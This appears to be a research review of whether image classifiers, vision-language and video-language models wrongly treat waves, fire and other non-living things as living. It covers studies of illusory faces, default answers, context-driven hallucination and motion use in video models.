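Most of these networks attributed less life to lookalikes than the visual cortex does, and correctly grouped them with non-living things. This is the opposite of mistaking a wave for an animal. If classifiers had a general tendency to put doubtful cases among the animals, we would expect to see it with objects that have eyes, legs and ears.

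This result may not carry over to waves, however. In the sets that Bracci and colleagues used, as in Boger and Firestone's anagrams, every non-living thing is manufactured, so the grouping could reflect whether things are natural rather than whether they are alive. A network that relied on naturalness would group a cow-shaped mug with an ordinary mug, but a wave with the animals. Texture could also have opposite effects in the two cases, because a mug's glazed surface is evidence against an animal, while foam or smoke might resemble white fur.

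In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) trained a linear classifier on the last layer of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, to separate animate from inanimate things. An animal's distance from the boundary between the two groups measures how easy it is to recognise as an animal by sight. Thorat and colleagues called this visual categorizability, and also measured it with a search task in people.

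The researchers wanted to separate this property from agency, which they measured by asking people how much each animal can think and feel. A dolphin and a trout are perhaps equally easy to recognise as animals, but people attribute more thought and feeling to the dolphin. The researchers chose 12 of 40 animals so that the network's measure and the agency ratings were almost unrelated, and showed these animals to 17 people in an fMRI scanner. They scored how "animate" the brain's response to each animal was.

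Agency and visual categorizability each contributed to the brain's scores. Agency correlated with the scores at 0.23 after controlling for visual categorizability, and visual categorizability correlated with them at 0.12 after controlling for agency. A model combining the two reached 0.37, close to the maximum of 0.39 that the noise in the data allowed. The brain's response therefore reflected something about thoughts and feelings that the network's measure of appearance did not capture.

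A simple boundary can separate animals from other things using VGG-16's features, which is some evidence for an internal category. But Thorat and colleagues counted plants as inanimate, along with cars and chairs, so the category they tested is closer to "looks like an animal" than to "is alive". Since a wave doesn't look much like an animal, a network that relied on such a category would usually classify it correctly.

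The category also has some odd members. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared VGG-16 with people on the odd-one-out task, in which participants pick the picture least like the other two. They used 4.7 million human choices. For the network, they took 20 million sets of three pictures, found the two pictures in each set that produced the most similar responses, and counted the third as the network's choice. From these choices they calculated 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Each picture has a score on each dimension, such as "round" or "food-related".

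One pair of dimensions related to animals. People's scores were high for animals in general, but the network's were very low for some pictures of animals and high for some things that are not animals, including natural objects, cages and mesh. The high scores for cages seem to reflect a shortcut like the one seen with birds and water, since animals are often photographed behind bars, but the study did not trace the cause.

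The natural objects are closer to the wave error. They suggest that this network errs in both directions, scoring some animals too low and some natural objects too high. But a high score on one of 70 dimensions does not mean that the classifier would label the picture as an animal, and the published examples do not show how waves or flames scored. The network also had a dimension that people described as fire-related, so it can group pictures of fire by something other than their likeness to animals.

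### Newer models

These networks are old (AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG and GoogLeNet from 2014), and people today are more likely to use a vision-language model to describe a photograph. More recent studies cover many more systems, but their questions are broader.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. The most widely shared dimensions tended to group pictures by the kind of thing shown, and some dimensions of this type were for animals. Dimensions found in only a few models were mostly hard to interpret. Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how many of its dimensions it shared with others. A grouping of animals is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to AlexNet or VGG, but we cannot tell from these results where newer models place borderline cases.

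Models that produce text also organise objects in a way that people can interpret. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 kinds of object from language models and multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. The 66 dimensions they derived were interpretable and clustered objects much as human judgements do.

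The agreement is far from complete and depends on how the model answers. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, against more than 450,000 human odd-one-out choices. When the models had to answer at once, they agreed with people 37% to 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they reasoned step by step first, agreement rose to 52–55%. Because people disagree with one another, no model could be expected to exceed about 69%.

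Further training on human choices, with written reasons for them, raised agreement to about 57%. These figures cover all kinds of objects, so the remaining disagreement may have nothing to do with whether the objects are alive. Since reasoning improved agreement, the wave error is worth testing with and without reasoning, because a model that answers immediately may make mistakes it would avoid by reasoning first.

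*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a closer successor to the mug experiments. The researchers collected about 1,200 pictures in 16 categories, 12 of them animals. About 500 showed the real thing and 700 showed lookalikes, including toys, statues, drawings and pareidolia, where a chance pattern resembles something. For each picture, they gave CLIP one description of a real example and one of a lookalike, and checked which matched better.

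The wording of the descriptions had a large effect on CLIP's accuracy. The best pair, "a photo of a real dog" and "an image of an object that looks like a dog" (with the category's name in place of "dog"), gave 81% accuracy. When the second description was "a photo of a dog pareidolia", accuracy fell to 59%, barely better than the roughly 58% that CLIP would have scored by always answering "lookalike".

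Cohen and colleagues then classified the pictures without using descriptions. For each category, they averaged CLIP's numerical representations of the lookalikes and subtracted the average for the real examples, which gave a direction in CLIP's internal space from real to lookalike. They averaged these directions over 15 categories and used the result to classify pictures in the category they had left out. This was 88% accurate, though they chose the cut-off that worked best, so the figure may be a little high. CLIP's image features contained information about what was real that the descriptions often failed to extract.

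That result helps explain CLIP's middle position in the study by Duyck and colleagues. An encoder can place a toy dog midway between dogs and objects and still separate it from real dogs along another direction. The result also means that a wrong answer from a vision-language model is weak evidence about its image features, because another question might have produced the right answer. But "real or lookalike" is a different distinction from "living or non-living", since real cars and real waves are not alive.

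### When the right label is missing

ImageNet's list of labels can force a classifier into an error that has nothing to do with movement, because some things have no label. The public list of classes includes the seashore, volcanoes and geysers, but has none for waves or for fire in general. The 53 categories of *THINGSplus* have no place for fire either. Bracci and colleagues broadly divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into animals (about 40%) and objects (about 60%). ImageNet has no class called "animal" or "living thing", so a researcher who wants to count such errors has to decide which of the 1,000 labels count as animals.

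A function called softmax converts the classifier's scores for the labels into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a classifier has only three labels and gives a photograph of a breaking wave a score of 2 for "Samoyed" (a fluffy white dog), 1 for "seashore" and 0 for "fountain". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, subtracting 5 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though all three labels now have much weaker support. The 67% means that "Samoyed" scored higher than the other labels, but the picture may still be a poor match for all three.

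About 40% of the 1,000 labels are animals, so a classifier that picked labels at random would choose an animal that often. If a classifier gave animal labels to 40% of a set of fire photographs, guessing could explain the result. To find an effect of movement, researchers would have to compare the fires with still, non-living things that also lack a label, such as bare rock faces or patches of sand. They could also add a class for fire, retrain the classifier and see how many of the errors disappear.

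A multiple-choice test can create the same problem for a vision-language model. If the options for a picture of smoke are "a dog", "a bird" and "a person", any answer is a false alarm because every option names a living thing.

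## When do multimodal models see a person or an animal in a non-living thing?

A vision-language model might report a person or an animal in a photograph of surf for at least three reasons. Something in the picture, such as a pattern in the foam, may resemble a face or a body. The model may default to that answer when the picture contains little evidence either way. Or the setting may suggest a living thing, as waves suggest a surfer.

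Resemblance, a default answer and context can all lead to the same wrong label, but changing the picture should affect each kind of error differently. Errors caused by resemblance should become rarer when researchers break up the pattern. Default answers should persist after that change, and might persist even with a blank picture. Errors caused by context should become rarer when the surroundings change. The best experiments on resemblance and default answers use illusory faces. The evidence on context comes from studies of object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the picture.

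### Illusory faces and face detectors

People see faces in clouds, coffee stains and electrical sockets, an effect called face pareidolia. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 web photographs that cause it. They removed pictures of real human and animal faces, marked where each illusory face was and recorded what it looked like. The faces resembled animals about as often as humans.

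The researchers tested a smaller and a larger version of RetinaFace, a detector trained on human faces. They trained each version further on different kinds of faces and measured its average precision on illusory faces. This score combines how many of the marked faces a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| Further training | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
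| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Detectors trained only on human faces missed most illusory faces. Hamilton and colleagues report that training on animal faces closed about half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This is true for the larger network, but for the smaller one, training on animal faces closed only 29% of the gap. The gap is between two detectors, so closing half of it does not mean getting halfway to human performance.

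Hamilton and colleagues also modelled which random patterns are likely to look like a face. In one version, a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each appearing exactly once in its own region, with no wrong features in any region. Suppose each type of feature turns up at random, on average λ times per region. A region then has the right feature exactly once with probability λe^(−λ), and none of the three wrong ones with probability e^(−3λ). Multiplying these gives λe^(−4λ) for one region, and for all four:

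probability of a face = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

The probability of a face at any one position in the pattern is highest when λ is 1/4, at about 1 in 14,000. A much plainer pattern has too few features to make a face, and a much busier one has too many that don't fit. At λ = 1, the probability is about 600 times lower. The researchers then showed people random noise ranging from smooth to fine-grained, and people reported the most faces at an intermediate level. The retrained detectors had a similar peak. If natural textures behave like this noise, billowing smoke should produce more illusory faces than a smooth swell or fine spray.

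### Taking the face away

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) had six vision models classify illusory faces as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, whereas a face detector only has to decide whether a face is present. They used the photographs from Hamilton and colleagues, cropped to the illusory face. The original annotators had judged 3,408 of these faces to be something other than human, so a model that labels one of them "human" disagrees with the annotators.

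For 400 of those faces, the researchers made three controls from the same photograph:

- **Background:** a square from elsewhere in the photograph, away from any marked face.
- **Shuffled tiles:** the face-like region cut into an 8 × 8 grid and rearranged, which keeps the colours and fine texture but destroys the layout.
- **Average colour:** a plain patch in the region's average colour.

Their measure, which they call pareidolic selectivity, is a simple difference:

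selectivity = rate of "human" answers on face-like regions − rate of "human" answers on a control

Selectivity against shuffling is positive when a model answers "human" more often with the face-like layout intact. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, answered "human" for 59% of the regions and 25% of their shuffled versions, a selectivity of 34 percentage points. Qwen2-VL, another open model, scored −7.8 because it answered "human" slightly more often after shuffling.

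| Model | Real faces | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 93% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 71% | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP, larger version | not tested | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT, without text | not tested | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

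LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL each called roughly half of the illusory faces human, but the controls showed that they did so for different reasons. LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face-like layout. Qwen2-VL also called every plain patch human, so "human" was largely its default answer.

Forcing the models to choose a category does not fully explain Qwen2-VL's answers. When Chen, Soydaner and Saunders asked it simply to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave much the same description when they supplied no image. LLaVA-1.5 described the patches as walls, and SmolVLM described them as solid colours.

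SmolVLM answered "human" for far fewer illusory faces, although it recognised nearly all the real ones. Its few "human" answers were almost all for intact regions. Its selectivity was still under 5 points, because selectivity cannot exceed the rate of "human" answers on intact regions. A model can therefore score low either because its answers don't depend on the layout or because it rarely answers "human", and only the separate rates can show which.

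The measure also counts only "human" answers. The smaller CLIP model labelled most illusory faces "animal". Labelling a wave "animal" would be just as wrong as labelling it "human", so a study of false "living" labels would need to count both.

### Changing the question but not the picture

The results above come from a prompt that described "human" as a human face, "animal" as an animal face, and so on, and "other" as "none of the above". Chen, Soydaner and Saunders repeated the test with two more prompts. One gave only the category names, and the other mentioned a possible face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns.

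| Wording | LLaVA-1.5, face-like region | LLaVA-1.5, plain patch | Qwen2-VL, face-like region | Qwen2-VL, plain patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11.0% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Categories described as faces | 59.0% | 0% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Wider categories and a hint of a face | 96.2% | 100% | 80.5% | 100% |

Under the broadest wording, LLaVA-1.5 no longer favored the face-like regions and called every plain patch human. A broader definition of "human" could justify more "human" answers for illusory faces, but not for a patch with no pattern. Qwen2-VL's default answer also depended on the wording. Given only the category names and no image, it chose whichever category was listed last. When the categories were described as faces, it chose "human" regardless of its position in the list.

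CLIP only matches pictures to texts, so it has no default answer in the same sense. If "other" is described as "none of the above", that text gives a scrambled picture little to match, and CLIP picks one of the face categories instead. The researchers then gave CLIP four texts for each category, including concrete ones for "other" such as a texture or pattern that is not a face. With these texts, the smaller model put 62% of shuffled regions in "other", up from 0.5%, and both models called intact regions human more often than any of the controls. This is another form of the missing-label problem in ImageNet classifiers, because CLIP has an option for non-living things but the wording "none of the above" makes it hard to choose.

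A "human" label in this experiment also does not always mean that the model has found a living person, because under the main wording it means "a human face", which reasonably describes some sockets. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders suggest that the models learned the word "face" from captions in which nearly all faces belong to people. In CLIP's representation of text, "a face" is closest to "a human face", which fits their explanation but does not establish it, since they did not retrain a model on different captions.

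### Default answers in larger models

The vision-language models in that study are small and old by current standards. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), while Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM have about 2 billion each. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a large current model.

Larger models do describe images they were not given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 subject areas and gave them to models without the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. These models were among the strongest available when tested, though newer ones have since replaced them.

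Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result, so a default answer can be quite specific. The researchers did not count how often models invented people or animals. Their results therefore show that large models can have defaults, but not that "person" is one of them.

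A missing image is also different from an uninformative one. When the image is missing, the question still implies that the user attached one, and a model may answer as if they had. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes a related comparison between answers to the same question with and without the image, to identify those that may not depend on it. For a photograph of fog or smoke, a plain patch is the closer control, because the model still receives an image.

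Plain pictures mislead models much less in some tests. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models completely black images and asked whether various everyday objects were present. Llama-3.2 wrongly answered yes 4% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL 5.5%, while LLaVA-1.6 never did. In a related test, the errors disappeared when the researchers took a majority vote over several phrasings. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, which called every plain patch human, could differ because of its size or because of the question it was asked. The question is probably part of the reason, since rewording it affected the smaller model's answers.

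### Animals that the scene suggests

Hosseini and colleagues designed their main experiment to measure expectation from context. For each object, they had GPT-4 list up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a feeder for a bird. An object detector then ranked photographs that did not contain the object by how clearly they showed each of these cues. The researchers asked the models whether the object was present and compared the photographs with the strongest and weakest signs of the cue:

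context effect = false "yes" rate with the cue − false "yes" rate without it

Across the everyday objects in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes 11.2% of the time with the cue and 1.4% without it. For LLaVA-1.6, the rates were 21.8% and 2.7%. The effect for animals varied widely.

| Animal | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | feeder, 18.3 points | building, 4.3 | bush, 4.0 |
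| Horse | saddle, 19.3 | tree, 7.0 | trailer, 6.0 |
| Cow | road, 17.3 | road, 10.3 | hill, 7.3 |
| Dog | toy, 8.0 | stick, 3.0 | bed, 8.7 |
| Bear | river, 1.3 | log, 0 | log, 0 |

The table gives the strongest of many cues for each model and animal, which inflates the numbers. In a companion test of how well models recognised objects that were present, the researchers ranked photographs at random, and the largest gaps still averaged 8 to 11 points on COCO. The smaller effects in the table could therefore be mostly noise, but LLaVA-1.6's results for birds, horses and cows are harder to dismiss as noise.

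A more serious limitation is that the photographs for each animal came from COCO's animal group, so they contained other animals. A model that wrongly reported a cow on a road may have misidentified a horse. In the wave error, by contrast, the model reports an animal when none is present.

The researchers came closer to that case by deleting the image patches that covered the object before the vision encoder processed them. Over all COCO objects, Qwen2-VL then wrongly answered yes 35.3% of the time with a strong cue and 15.1% without one. Riding boots raised its false "yes" rate for horses by 38.3 points. The deleted patches leave a gap roughly where the horse was, which might itself be a clue, and models rarely encounter such pictures in training. These rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary photographs without horses.

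After the researchers deleted the surfboard from photographs, Llama-3.2 still reported a surfboard 32.1 points more often when there were waves. This doesn't measure how often waves make a model report a person, because a surfboard isn't alive and the surfer may well have remained in the picture. The study excluded people, partly because "person" is such a broad category that strong cues are hard to find.

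Newer and larger models still make these errors. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) asked models about absent objects that suited the scene, such as a sheep in a field that contained only a cow. GPT-5 wrongly answered yes to 15.6% of these questions, compared with 3.9% when the absent objects were chosen at random. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the rates were 16.1% and 2.9%. The researchers did not report people and animals separately. Among the errors they classified, all of which persisted under four different phrasings, the most common source was the overall scene.

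Relying on context also caused models to miss objects that were present. GPT-5 missed about 18% of randomly chosen objects and 28% of those that seemed out of place. A model that relied on context like this might report a surfer who isn't there and overlook a deer standing in the surf.

It is unclear which part of a model produces these errors. *NoLan* (2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5 reported an object that wasn't in the image, its vision encoder could still detect that the object was missing. This suggests that the language model causes the errors. But when Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from Qwen2-VL's encoder, the classifiers' recognition of objects outside their usual surroundings dropped about as much as the full model's. The encoder and the language model probably both contribute, in proportions that vary between models and objects.

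Even when a picture is clear, a model may answer based on what an object usually looks like, much as it may answer based on what a scene usually contains. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested large, recent models on pictures of objects with an essential part removed, and the models often reported that the part was still visible.

### Which causes could apply to waves and fire?

Context is the most plausible cause when a model falsely reports a person beside the sea, because surfers and swimmers often appear with waves. With fire, a model should be more likely to report people near a campfire than near a lava flow. No study covered here measured either case, and the effect varies too much across other objects to estimate its size for waves or fire.

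However, context would lead a model to add a person to the scene, not necessarily to treat the wave as alive. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a beach photograph contains a person may have classified the water correctly but reported a swimmer who isn't there. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the model where the person is or what the wave is. If the model called the wave itself an animal, resemblance or a default answer would be a better explanation than context.

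Resemblance could matter for particular pictures, such as smoke that forms a face. It is less likely to matter for most pictures of waves and flames, which have nothing like the eyes and mouth in the illusory-face photographs. Those photographs are also an extreme sample, because Hamilton and colleagues collected them for their resemblance to faces.

A model is more likely to give a default answer when a picture has little detail, as with fog, distant smoke or a small crop of water. But Qwen2-VL also labeled 51.5% of ordinary backgrounds as human, and did so more often for the more textured half (56.5%) than for the plainer half (46.5%). A crop of surf is closer to those backgrounds than to a plain patch, so a model with this kind of default might mislabel it under a similar prompt. It would presumably also mislabel a crop of gravel, which has texture but does not move.

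All of these errors occurred in still pictures. Implied motion could have contributed to some of them, but the researchers did not compare things that seem to be moving with similar things at rest, such as a breaking wave with a flat sea. Without that comparison, if a model wrongly reports a living thing in a photograph of surf, that is weak evidence that it associates movement with life.

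## Do video models use motion, or what single frames show?

A film of breaking waves contains real motion, but a video-language model may answer from what single frames show. A model can fail to use motion because the motion is missing from its input, because it is lost during processing, or because the model's training never made motion useful for answering questions.

### From the clip to the answer

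Frame sampling removes some motion before the model processes anything. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models take one frame per second by default. At that rate, a wave that takes eight seconds to come in would appear in eight frames, enough to show it approaching. A flame that flickers ten times a second would appear only once every ten flickers, as a series of unrelated shapes, and no later stage could recover the flicker.

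Sampling more frames per second helps only up to a point. On Li and colleagues' test of fine timing, Gemini 3 Pro solved 48.2% of the items at one frame per second, 56.2% at five and 49.7% at ten. GPT-5 and two open models also did best at five.

Some vision encoders combine frames instead of processing each one separately, but this doesn't always preserve motion. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, examined the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. The encoder first merges neighbouring frames in pairs, but its filters treat both frames almost identically, so it mostly averages them. After that, none of its 32 layers passes information between pairs.

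The researchers then trained probes on this model to identify whether a camera was panning left, panning right, zooming in or zooming out. A probe on the encoder's output was right 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes on later stages, which receive only the information the encoder captured, were right 32% to 37% of the time.

Lee and colleagues got almost the opposite result in a test with a single moving object. The model they used, LLaVA-Video, retained the direction of movement at every stage except the last.

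| Stage | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Projector | 96.5% |
| Video features inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Point where the language model produces its answer | 95.3% |
| The answer itself | 27.6% |

The type of movement probably explains part of the difference. When an object crosses the scene, each frame shows where it is, so a probe given all the frames can work out the direction from the positions. A camera movement shifts the whole picture, and no single object reveals it. An incoming wave is more like the crossing object, since each frame shows how far it has come. The two models also have different encoders, which may also contribute to the difference.

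Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's video training set depend on direction, so training did little to teach the model to connect the direction to the right answer. Hints in the prompt, such as a grid of coordinates, raised accuracy to only 34.7%. Training on 100,000 synthetic clips of simple shapes raised it to 99.7% on similar clips, but accuracy rose less on clips with realistic objects and backgrounds. When the researchers also trained the model to predict how far the object had moved between neighbouring frames, it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than the original on real videos, although this training used only synthetic ones.

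Information about speed fades earlier than information about direction. In the model that Kim and colleagues trained on ordinary captions and questions, a probe could read relative speed from the projector's output 84% of the time. At the point where the language model produces its answer, the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Motion as a separate input

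Earlier video classifiers avoided some of these losses by receiving motion separately, in the form of optical flow. Optical flow is a map of apparent movement between two frames. It gives each point in the picture two numbers, u and v, for how far the point moves horizontally and vertically. Classical methods for computing it assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves:

brightness at (x, y) in the first frame = brightness at (x + u, y + v) in the second

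If a dark speck moves from position (10, 20) to position (13, 20), its flow is (3, 0). For each small area, the computer looks for the values of u and v that come closest to satisfying the equation. Surf and fire fit the assumption badly, because foam appears and vanishes, and flames change brightness as they move. So their flow maps are likely to be less accurate than a walking dog's.

Two-stream networks, introduced in 2014, combined the scores of two networks, one that took a still frame and one that took a stack of flow maps from successive frames. The motion network received no colour or texture, so for a film of waves it could not use the appearance of water as evidence against the label "person". This design could therefore learn the rule "it moves, so it is alive" quite directly, though it could also learn how waves move.

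Most video-language models have no such second stream, but Lee and colleagues list some recent ones that use optical flow again. Vision scientists also still use the idea. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) used optical flow to turn films of actions into moving dots, so that a single frame shows almost nothing, and studied how people and a two-pathway model recognise the actions without training on such films.

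### How much does the background decide?

Without a separate motion input, a model can classify many videos correctly by recognising the setting. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this static bias in TimeSformer, an action classifier that can compare frames with one another. They used software that makes three altered copies of each clip. One copy has the people removed and the gaps filled in, one has everything except the people blanked out, and one puts the people in front of the background from a different kind of action. The first copy gives a simple measure:

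background-only ratio = accuracy with the people removed ÷ accuracy on the original clips

The researchers tested the classifier on 32 kinds of action that people have trouble recognising when the frames are out of order. It correctly classified 80.9% of the original clips. With the people removed, it still chose the original action for about 62% of the clips (a background-only ratio of 0.770 × 80.9%). When the background came from a different action, it named the person's real action only 9.6% of the time.

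All 32 labels were human actions, so the classifier could not answer that a clip had nobody in it. Its naming an action in such a clip is therefore weak evidence that it detected a person who wasn't there. The filled-in gaps may also keep a faint trace of the person's outline and movement.

To reduce the bias, Kobayashi and colleagues trained an ordinary TimeSformer alongside a static network. They shuffled the frames of the static network's clips or repeated a single frame throughout, so it had to rely mainly on static information. One penalty pushed the TimeSformer's features to be statistically independent of the static network's, so that the TimeSformer had to use information that the static network could not. Another penalty applied when the TimeSformer's features revealed the type of scene.

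| | 32 actions: before | After | UCF101: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original clips | 80.9% | 73.9% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Background-only ratio | 77.0% | 66.5% | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Person-only ratio | 23.4% | 26.5% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Accuracy with swapped background | 9.6% | 14.6% | 19.6% | 25.5% |
| Errors that follow the new background | 36.3% | 29.4% | 32.7% | 27.5% |

On UCF101, a collection of 101 actions, the bias fell with almost no loss of accuracy. On the 32 actions, accuracy fell by seven points, and the classifier still chose the original action for about 49% of the clips without people. Some loss is expected, since many of the earlier correct answers must have depended on the background. But on 13 of the UCF101 actions that people find hard to recognise without several frames, a version without the scene penalty cut the background-only ratio from 79.4% to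 67.3% and raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.8%.

The method reduced static bias, but most of it remained. It also addressed only one kind of classifier, which is much smaller and more specialised than a model that can answer questions about any video.

### Videos that are noise until they move

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, removed everything except motion. Their test set, SpookyBench, has 451 videos: 210 show words, 184 show objects and 57 show moving scenes. For each word or object, the researchers began with the outline of the shape and two patterns of random black and white dots. They then filled each pixel as follows, where v is a speed and t is the time:

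- **Inside the shape:** the first pattern, shifted by v × t in one direction.
- **Outside the shape:** the second pattern, shifted by v × t in the opposite direction.

A single frame shows only random dots, with no visible shape. When the video plays, the dots inside the shape drift one way and the rest drift the other way, which makes the shape visible. For moving scenes, the researchers estimated the distance of each point in real footage and moved only the dots within a chosen range of distances, usually the foreground. The videos resemble point-light displays, which show a moving body only as dots at its joints, but a single frame of a point-light display can still hint at the body's shape.

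Six people identified 98% of the contents. All 29 models in the results scored 0%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B. Step-by-step instructions to look for areas moving in different directions made no difference. More lenient marking, in which a language model accepted synonyms and partly correct answers, made no difference either.

Low frame rates explain only part of the failure. People identified 95.6% of a sample of the videos at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at ten, 12.8% at five and none at one. A model that takes one frame per second therefore lacks information that people also need. But the four models tested at different rates still scored 0% at 30 frames per second.

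Another possible explanation is that the models had not been trained on such unusual videos. To test this, the researchers trained InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on sets of 100, 400 and 1,100 SpookyBench-style videos, with up to 30 passes through each set. Both models still scored 0% on the test videos.

The scores rose sharply when the researchers made the motion visible in single frames. They computed optical flow with a classical method and drew the boundaries between differently moving areas onto the frames.

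| With motion boundaries marked | Words | Objects | Moving scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% | 70.5% | 1.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 59.1% |

Moving scenes remained hard for the models because the scenes' boundaries came out broken and difficult to interpret. With words and objects, the models could use the information once they no longer had to compare frames to get it.

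Sethuraman and colleagues found something similar with ordinary footage. They cut each frame into strips and spread the strips over several frames, so that no frame showed the whole scene. On questions about the order of events, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, while people's accuracy barely fell. Putting the same strips side by side in one picture restored most of the lost accuracy in every model tested.

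Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that current architectures cannot extract purely temporal patterns, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the models fail. The researchers also trained V-JEPA 2, an encoder that processes video frames together, and DINOv3, an image encoder, to detect whether a video contained any hidden shape. Both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, even on the training videos. Large networks can often memorise 100 training examples, so the training procedure or the input may have caused this failure, rather than the architecture. The researchers had shrunk the frames from 960 × 540 pixels to 256 × 256, which would blend many of the dots into grey, since the dots were at most three pixels wide.

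Encoders from the same family do capture motion in ordinary footage, as Kim and colleagues showed for speed. Upadhyay and colleagues also report that word detection jumps from about 0% to 85.7% above a certain signal strength. This jump is hard to reconcile with a score of 0% for every model, unless it was measured on easier videos.

Qwen models tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained. These wrong answers are slight evidence that the models don't treat movement alone as a sign of life, since a model that did might have answered "dog" or "person" for drifting dots. The evidence is only slight because the prompts for the object videos said that the video contained a common object.

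The newest models in the results date from 2025, and scores for 2026 models do not appear to be public, so the zeros may be out of date. SpookyBench is also an extreme case. Each frame of a real film of waves shows the water and its position, so a model can detect that a wave is moving without the ability SpookyBench tests.

### Actions that never happen

In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what models rely on to describe a video when they don't use motion. They define motion hallucination as reporting a human movement that is absent from the video. They took 11,306 clips from existing collections, averaging about eight seconds, and wrote 40,493 questions about them. They tested ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving each 32 frames per clip.

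Some of the questions named an action that suits the scene but doesn't happen in the clip. To choose these actions, the researchers counted how often each action occurs in 15 kinds of scene and calculated how strongly it is tied to each one:

association = log (share of the action in this scene ÷ share of the action in all scenes)

If cooking made up 5% of the actions in kitchens and 1% of actions overall, the ratio would be 5 and its logarithm positive. The researchers chose actions that were common in the scene and had a positive association with it.

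Other questions were about outcomes. The researchers took clips of 11 kinds of movement with predictable endings, such as dives, jumps and throws, and cut each clip just before the ending. For a dive, they removed the entry into the water. They then asked whether the clip showed the ending.

Models often answer yes regardless of the video, so the researchers asked both whether the video showed the action and whether it showed no one doing it, then averaged the accuracy on the two questions. A model that guessed or always answered yes would score about 50%. The first two columns of results below give this average for actions that were absent from the video. The last column gives the share of open-ended descriptions that included the missing outcome.

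| Model | Correct: action suggested by the scene | Correct: outcome cut from the clip | Descriptions that invented the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-LM | 73.3% | 37.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 61.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% |
| Molmo2 | 57.0% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| Tarsier2 | 56.0% | 30.1% | 5.7% |
| InternVL3 | 55.5% | 5.6% | 66.2% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52.0% | 19.4% | 52.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 49.8% | 48.7% | 54.0% |
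| LLaVA-Video | 46.5% | 7.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.1% | 14.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 39.2% | 42.3% | 66.8% |

When asked about actions that the scene suggested but that didn't happen, most models did little better than guessing, and four did worse. The same models were right 78% to 92% of the time about actions that did happen, so a test that asked only about those would have made them look reliable.

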